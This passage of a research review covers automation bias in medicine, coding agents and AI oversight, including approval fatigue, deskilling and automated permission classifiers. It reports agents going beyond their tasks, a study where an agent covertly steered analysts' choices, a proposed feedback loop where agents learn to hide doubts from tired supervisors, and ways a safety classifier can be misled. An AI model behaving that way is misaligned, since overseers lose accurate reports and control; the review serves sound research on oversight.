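These averages understate the effect of the errors, because three of the six recommendations given to the second group were sound. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group chose the right diagnosis in only about 62 percent of the cases with errors. Some doctors may never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

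The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) included such a group but planted no errors. Its 50 doctors scored a median of 76 percent with a language model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Besides accepting bad advice, doctors can evidently fail to use good advice.

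### Estimating tumour cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counted both kinds of change. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images again after a two-week break with estimates from a working AI system. About half of the system's estimates were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

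Some genetic tests are reliable only if a sample contains enough tumour cells. For one such test the threshold is 25 percent, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that figure. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the system's help, or 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone followed the system to a wrong answer. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed it to a correct one.

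By that count the system did slightly more harm than good, yet the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. This is possible because an estimate can move closer to the truth but end up on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, if the true figure is 24 percent, an expert who first says 20 might settle on 26 after seeing the system's estimate of 30.

The 7 percent, like the similar rates in Goddard's review, is a share of all aided estimates, and it may include experts who would have changed their minds anyway. Practice may also explain part of the average improvement, because the experts always made their aided estimates second.

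For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. There were 19 harmful reversals with the time limit and 19 without it, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Experts moved further towards the system's estimates when they were short of time. Those with more years of experience moved less.

### A system that stops working

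*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when a system that has been working well breaks down, unlike the pathologists' system, which made mistakes throughout. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 heart sound recordings, saw a visual display of each one, and classified them as normal or abnormal.

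Participants also received a classification from an AI system, which they understood had been right 96 percent of the time in testing. But the experimenters had set its answers by hand, making them right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. The experimenters also paired each sound in the last ten with the display from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

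Half of the participants saw the system's answer before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first and could then revise it, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

Participants classified 81.45 percent of the first ten recordings correctly and 58.33 percent of the last ten. The later recordings were not noticeably harder, since some participants answered before seeing the recommendation, and their unaided answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start. The mismatched displays are also unlikely to explain the drop on their own, because participants had the same displays when they answered alone. Every recommendation for the last ten recordings was wrong, and participants accepted about 42 percent of these recommendations.

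Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 reported a decline.

Answering before seeing the system's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52.08 percent of the time, compared with 64.58 percent for those who saw the system's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this difference might not replicate, but the experiment gives no reason to expect a benefit in this task.

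Giving way to the system was reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor classifies 80 percent of heart sounds correctly, believes that the system gets 96 percent right, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the chance that the system is right is

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 86 percent

The doctor should therefore usually change their answer, but they should expect to disagree with such a system on only about two in ten recordings. In the last block, they would disagree on about eight in ten, which is strong evidence that the system has failed.

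Many participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. Those who answered first lost confidence in their unaided answers, although their accuracy did not fall. Trust in the system also fell, but more slowly, and ended slightly above the middle of the five-point scale.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest judging human oversight by whether the person and the system together do better than the system alone, or by whether they do at least as well as the person alone. In the first block of the experiment, participants with the system's help did worse than the system itself, which was right 90 percent of the time. In the later blocks, they did better than the system but worse than people working unaided.

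Real malfunctions may be slower or more erratic, and a doctor at work can examine the patient. But the participants had no competing tasks and could replay each recording as often as they liked. Experience made no clear difference here, unlike in the mammography and pathology studies, although nearly half of the participants reported having no experience.

### Cognitive surrender

Members of the public also accept wrong answers when they can choose whether to ask an AI system. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents.

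In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 had a chatbot based on GPT-4o on the same screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation each time. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 percent when it was set to give the wrong one, even though they consulted it on only slightly more than half of the puzzles.

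When people consulted the AI system, they gave its answer 93 percent of the time if the answer was right and 80 percent if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning about the problem altogether.

The experiments recorded people's answers, which cannot show that people had stopped reasoning. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some people may have thought of the wrong answer first and taken the chatbot's reply as confirmation, so the 14-point drop below the unaided score is better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the 80 percent figure.

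The second experiment added a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle for about half of its 485 participants. The limit lowered scores whether people worked alone or with the chatbot, but there was no clear evidence that it made them worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other participants. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the money and the feedback. The feedback may have mattered more, since the chance to win a bonus, without feedback, did not improve the performance of Beck and colleagues' online workers.

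### When right advice outweighs wrong advice

These experiments also show how much people gain from right answers. If right advice raises accuracy by G points and wrong advice lowers it by H points, the advice helps on average when it is right more often than

H / (G + H)

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, G was 25.2 and H was 14.3, so the chatbot would have helped on average if it was right more than 36 percent of the time. The same calculation for the third experiment gives a different threshold for each group:

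| | Solved alone | Solved when the chatbot was right | Solved when it was wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 45.8 percent | 71.0 percent | 31.5 percent | 36 percent |
| **Third experiment, no bonus or feedback** | 42.4 percent | 68.5 percent | 30.7 percent | 31 percent |
| **Third experiment, bonus and feedback** | 64.2 percent | 81.0 percent | 45.5 percent | 53 percent |

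People with a bonus and feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but wrong answers lowered their scores more, by about 19 points compared with 12, because they would have solved more puzzles alone. The bonus and feedback seem to have made people think harder about every puzzle, with or without the chatbot, but wrong answers still had a large effect.

The thresholds depend on the assumptions that people would treat a more accurate chatbot in the same way, and that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. In medicine, a missed disease may do far more harm than an unnecessary test.

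The doctors who benefit most from AI help may also be the least able to spot its mistakes. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of AI help in finding collapsed lungs, cites earlier work in which the most junior readers improved most with AI, and contrasts it with the mammography study, where inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled. The pattern has exceptions. In the collapsed-lung study itself, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

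### Fluent text and stated confidence

A cockpit alert gives only a conclusion, but a language model can also explain its answer. People often take clear, confident writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject. This is a useful clue only if people who know less also write less clearly or confidently. A language model can write just as well when it is wrong. If 90 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong answers sound confident, readers can't use a confident tone to tell which answers are right.

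An experiment with lay people suggests that written explanations make AI advice more persuasive, whether the advice is right or wrong. DHInsights, a health technology news site, reports that when the AI diagnosis was right, explanations from a language model improved participants' diagnostic accuracy by 13.4 percent, more than the diagnosis alone did. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 percent with an explanation and 14.6 percent without one.

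Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington found a similar problem when they compared people's screening of proposals with the judgments of four experts. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a language model's recommendation to pass or reject a proposal brought people's decisions closer to the experts' when it came alone, but not when it came with a written rationale. The rationale mattered most when the model recommended rejection, and a persuasive argument could then lead people to discard a good idea.

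In one experiment, explanations from a biased AI model had no clear effect on clinicians' accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were 61.7 percent accurate with the systematically biased model and 63.9 percent accurate when it also explained its predictions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A finished appearance may affect people much as confident prose does. Anthropic compared conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or a program, with other conversations. Users who received an artifact were 3.7 percentage points less likely to verify facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning, according to The Decoder. But they may have tested the program or checked the document outside the conversation, and the two kinds of conversation arise in different situations.

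People also become more confident in their own answers when an AI system helps them. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77 percent with the chatbot and 65 percent without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. The pathologists' confidence also rose with AI help, from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale, and they relied more on the system when they felt more confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

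In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were more often right when they felt surer, but they were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on people to ask for a second opinion when they are unsure.

Fluency cannot be the whole explanation, because people also followed wrong answers from the heart-sound system, which gave only the word "normal" or "abnormal", and wrong mammography suggestions, which were just categories. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. The experiments on explanations come close to testing it, although an explanation adds arguments as well as fluency.

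Telling people how accurate a system is can also mislead them. Some participants heard that the heart-sound system was 96 percent accurate, but this soon stopped being true. A rating for each answer may be more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors consulted ChatGPT-5.1. Some also saw its benchmark accuracy and a colour-coded rating that other language models gave each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

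### Questions with no right answer

An AI system's arguments can also influence choices where no answer is clearly wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended whether the cooperative should expand the programme or end it.

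Along the way they had to make four choices between defensible methods. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Its hidden instructions also told it to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

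The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. When they had already taken a side, they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option than if it agreed with them. The agent's preferences on methods also predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, although this analysis was exploratory. The recommendation the agent favoured, which was decided by a separate coin flip, had no statistically significant effect.

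Most of the analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. A reader of those explanations would have had little reason to suspect that the agent had influenced the analysts.

These choices do not count as over-reliance, because both options were defensible and an analyst without a strong view could sensibly accept a good argument for either. Analysts who did not mention the agent may still have been aware of its influence, since someone convinced by an argument may not think its source worth mentioning.

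The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 55 percent of analyses done without AI and 6 percent done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But the researchers warn that if many teams use the same agent and it favours the same methods each time, their results may agree because of the agent yet look like independent confirmation.

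## Can people supervise AI agents, and does long use weaken the skill this takes?

People who use an AI agent have to judge its actions as well as its answers. An agent can delete files or send data to another computer while it works, and the finished work may show no trace of this. Many agents therefore ask for permission before they act, so the user has to supervise the agent much as an airline pilot supervises an autopilot.

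### A programmer and a hundred requests

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. The agent asks to search the program's files, and the programmer reads the request and approves it. The agent then asks to run some tests, edit a file and run the tests again. After 40 requests, none of which the programmer has had reason to refuse, the agent asks to run "python3 setup.py".

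A command that runs the file setup.py looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives it as an example of a request that people cannot judge from its text. The paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved uninformative requests.

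The programmer does the supervisor's job that Sheridan described, from planning the work to learning from it. An agent that carries out each step once a person approves it is at about level 5 on Sheridan's scale. But if the programmer approves requests without reading them, inattention alone can let a mistake do harm, as it can at level 6.

Reading every request takes time. Suppose the agent makes 100 requests a day, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and reading one properly takes 20 seconds. The programmer then spends about 33 minutes a day reading, which adds up to more than five hours for each harmful request. That is worthwhile if the request would delete the shop's customer records, but not if it would delete a file that the programmer can easily restore.

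### Approval fatigue

People who face many permission requests may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming agent accepted 93 percent of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful person would also approve nearly everything a good agent asks to do. Users did reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposed. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wants, and correcting it early saves work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers did much of their supervision during planning so that they would have less to do later.

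To test people's attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

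Fatigue may explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, but most testers approved the command even early on. They were working in a test environment, so they may have assumed nothing could go wrong. People might be more careful with their own projects, although they would also see dangerous requests less often.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a simulation in which people supervised an agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the agent's task, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that people explicitly approved most of the seven. These requests were harder to reject than a plainly destructive command because they seemed helpful.

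Salerno and colleagues also surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

People who carefully check an agent's code do not necessarily check its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading passwords or connecting to the internet. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

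Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who take more risks may also come across more problems, so the difference does not show that learning about problems makes people careless.

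### What experienced users do

Some people may approve fewer steps because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns (from when Claude starts working until it stops) compared with 5 percent for new users.

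Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for moments when people need to step in, which would be a sensible use of limited attention. However, users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, so part of the increase in interruptions may come from people interrupting where they would once have refused. People most often interrupted to give missing technical information or corrections (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures do not measure how many harmful actions people stopped or missed.

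*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) supports the more favourable interpretation. It drew on 13 observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, who planned the agents' work, supervised it actively and gave the agents only a few tasks at a time. Supervision can be tiring, though. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers agreed that agents reduced their workload but also found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

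Programmers also supervise agents by reviewing the changes they propose to a program. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed agents' changes to public software projects in 2025. They compared the first and second half of each person's reviews:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviews that approved the change** | 30.1 percent | 36.8 percent |
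| **Median time between submission and review** | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The average number of comments on specific lines of code also fell, from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The longer times probably reflect waiting, since they were measured from when the agent submitted the change. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

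Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. They argue that people with good reason to trust the agents more would still have inspected the code as closely as before. But someone with good reason to trust an agent has less reason to inspect its work, and better code gives reviewers less to comment on. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that it may have improved.

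### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. They apply Bainbridge's argument about industrial automation to AI agents, in roughly four steps:

1. Agents can do costly or irreversible things, and developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions beforehand, so somebody has to supervise them while they work.
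2. That person must follow the agent's plans, reasoning and actions, which appear faster than anyone can properly review them, while also pursuing their own goals.
3. People cope by taking shortcuts. Some assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These examples come from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers.
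4. As the agent does more of the work, people get less practice and know less about what it is doing, so they find its mistakes harder to spot.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose a feedback loop in how agents are trained. Developers often train AI models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. If tired supervisors approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more such summaries, which make people less likely to check the agent's work.

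Suppose an agent can describe the same work in a long report that mentions three doubts or a short one that mentions none. An alert supervisor approves both equally often, but a tired one approves 70 percent of the long reports and 95 percent of the short ones. If training rewards approval, the agent will learn to leave out its doubts, even if they are justified and no developer wanted this.

The paper reports no experiment of its own. The surveys of developers support its claims that supervision is demanding and that people take shortcuts. The evidence for lost skill is weaker because much of it concerns people who use AI for other work. One study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and do not show that it has occurred in the training of any agent.

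They consider three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. The tasks do differ, but that does not show that people cannot adapt. Experienced users interrupt more often, which may mean that some already have.

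The second objection is that better explanations and records of agents' actions will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations don't much help someone too tired to study them, and can encourage misplaced trust. Tools may still help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, although this may be because careful people are more likely both to inspect the comparison and to review actions closely.

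The last objection is that people will not need to supervise AI systems that reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet built such systems, and that training them on human approval would pass on the approvers' weaknesses. This reply is strongest against training on approval alone, since developers can also train agents on results a computer can check.

The paper takes its proposals from earlier research and does not test them on people supervising agents. An agent could ask people to record their own view before showing its recommendation, or group related steps so that people can review them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them practise without AI, and avoid giving oversight to anyone who benefits from approval. They could also plant known errors to check whether supervisors still catch them, or look for people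 who review faster and faster without rejecting more. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

### Do people lose the skill itself?

A supervisor who misses an error may be inattentive but still have the skill to recognise it, so to measure skill, researchers have to test how well people work without the machine.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step or recognising a failed instrument. Those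 whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

The researchers did not test these pilots before they began using automation, so the study cannot show how much skill the pilots lost. But it suggests that physical and mental skills may fade at different rates. A programmer who supervises an agent mainly needs mental skills, such as following what a program does and noticing when something is wrong.

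Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

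Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes between the two periods could still explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and differences between patients as possible explanations.

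Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a polyp. They may instead have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively on days when no marks appeared.

A later study in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

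| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate afterwards did not differ significantly from their rate at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. They seem neither to have lost skill nor to have learned from the AI system, though three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

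The experienced doctors in Norway got no measurable benefit from AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. They also stopped using it completely before the last phase, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. Both results could be right if switching back and forth makes people less attentive without reducing their skill. The Polish decline may also have had nothing to do with AI.

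Evidence about programmers is thinner. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents named losing their understanding of the code as a leading concern. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students with agents did better at first but understood the code less well. A programmer who did not write a particular program may know less about it without having become less skilled, but will still find it harder to supervise an agent that changes it.

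### Can software do the checking?

If people approve requests without reading them, a second AI system could check them instead. Anthropic made this the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Its check lets most actions go ahead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When given the same commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 percent.

The testers and the automated check together would have caught only 943, because the testers refused just six commands that the check allowed. Adding an inattentive person to the automated check would therefore have helped very little. This comparison uses clearly dangerous commands, which suit an automated check. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, the check missed 17 percent. Anthropic found that in the missed cases the check had usually detected the danger but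 wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated checking is better than constant requests for approval, but asks for more independent evidence of how well it resists attacks. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) gives the example of a malicious software package disguised as a normal step in running tests.

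An automated check can also rely too much on another program. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the check so that they cannot lead it to classify a dangerous action as safe. The check did worse when the developers also gave it Claude's messages and the results of Claude's actions.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this kind of deference in language models that look for security flaws. They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations, using 916 pairs of program functions, each pair made up of a flawed version and a repaired one. The models received notes from a tool that analyses code without running it. Some notes were true, while others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing one was missing. The models could see the code, so they could have identified the false notes.

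For one model, deepseek-chat, the two kinds of false note had opposite effects:

| | Correct with true notes | Correct with false notes |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed code, false assurance** | 75 percent | 64 percent |
| **Repaired code, false alarm** | 67 percent | 79 percent |

The false alarms seem to have helped because the model looked for the supposedly missing safety check and found it. After a false assurance, it more often simply accepted the note. It disputed false alarms in 80 percent of its answers and false assurances in 28 percent.

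Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly reduced how often four of them detected flaws, by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any model. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, so the results do not show how often real tools would mislead a model.

When asked to check each note separately, deepseek-chat refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. It could therefore identify most of the false assurances, but it often did not check them during an audit. This closely fits the definition of automation bias, except that the one relying on the assurances is a language model rather than a person.

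Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims raised its accuracy on flawed code with false assurances from 64 to 82 percent, but on new code only from 38 to 45 percent, a gain that could be chance. A separate checking step worked better. When deepseek-chat first checked every note against the code and then received a list of the notes it had refuted, its accuracy on another set of code rose from 54 to 66 percent. The same step raised the accuracy of a second model, qwen-plus, from 78 to 84 percent, but this difference was not statistically significant.

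## What reduces automation bias?

Telling people to check a computer's output does little by itself to reduce automation bias. Some remedies work better, such as teaching people about the errors they are likely to make, letting them see the system fail, and making its output easier to check. The evidence is much stronger for commission errors than for omission errors. Some remedies also make people reject correct advice more often, so they can reduce over-reliance without improving decisions overall.

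### Instructions, training and warnings

Skitka tested several remedies in her flight simulation with 144 students. For half of the crews, which had one or two members, the word "Verify" appeared with each of the aid's instructions. The crews also received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| **Students learned that they could check the aid** | 3.84 |
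| **Students learned that they must check it** | 3.31 |
| **Students learned that they must check it, and about omission and commission errors** | 2.59 |

The students who learned about the errors followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either other group, though they still followed 43 percent of them. Ordering students to check made no significant difference, and neither did the "Verify" prompt or a second crew member.

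None of the remedies significantly reduced omission errors. A trained person can check a wrong instruction, but when the aid misses an event, nothing prompts the person to look. A modest benefit could also have gone undetected, because each kind of training had only about 32 crews and the number of omission errors varied widely between crews.

Broader training in AI does not make people immune to automation bias. Flawed AI advice still misled the trained doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

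A short warning about AI errors can reduce automation bias. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 university students to classify images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system labelled each image and was always wrong about one type of image. On those images, students who had first read that 20 percent of the system's recommendations were wrong made errors 13 percent of the time. The error rate was 20 percent among students who had read that 80 percent were correct, and 29 percent among those who had read nothing about the system's accuracy.

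Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the images with AI advice. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that "20 percent wrong" works better than "80 percent correct". The students who had read nothing about accuracy later estimated that the system was wrong 22 percent of the time. The true figure was 17 percent, and the other groups' estimates were further off. The students who had read nothing seem to have noticed that the system made mistakes but followed its advice anyway.

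In a second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be wrong or biased also helped. In a third, students who received a warning still made more errors than students who worked without AI.

The warnings in the first experiment did not lead to more errors on images that the system classified correctly. This is weak evidence that warnings don't cause under-reliance, because most of these images were so easy that students almost always got them right.

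### Seeing the system fail

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some encountered wrong diagnoses from the aid, while others were only told that it could be wrong. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the second, though still not completely.

In the later life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who had experienced an early mistake were also less likely to accept the final wrong diagnosis.

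People can learn from a failure only if they notice it, which may be why early errors had no clear effect on the online workers in Beck and colleagues' study. Training should therefore show people the right answer after each failure.

Seeing failures can also cause under-reliance, as it did in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. Trainers could reduce this risk by showing how often the system is right and how often people are wrong without it.

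### Accountability and money

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The 1998 cockpit study found no such effect among professional pilots, who may have felt accountable already.

In a workplace, accountability could even encourage over-reliance. If a hospital investigates every doctor who overrides a correct alert but excuses those who follow a wrong one, following alerts is safer for the doctor. The hospital could avoid this by holding doctors accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, whether or not they followed the alert.

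Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. In one of five experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 114 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI system. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers when a correct answer paid more. Beck and colleagues' bonus had no such effect, perhaps because only the most accurate 10 percent of workers could win it.

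### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing originated in medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists and of pauses before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing on 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly in 75 percent of the pictures and explained its suggestions. Depending on the form, participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

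With cognitive forcing, participants chose the AI system's wrong ingredient 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent when the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The three forms did not differ significantly from one another. But cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy overall. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient. The middle row is a calculation from the other two, so it is only approximate:

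| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pictures the AI got wrong** | 49 percent | 8 percent | 27 percent |
| **Pictures the AI got right** | 40 percent | 72 percent | 67 percent |
| **All pictures** | 42 percent | 56 percent | 57 percent |

Cognitive forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI system was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the system was right. If these effects held at other error rates, cognitive forcing would improve overall accuracy only with a system that was wrong more than about 21 percent of the time (5 / 24). With a system that was wrong 5 percent of the time, it would reduce overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. It could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

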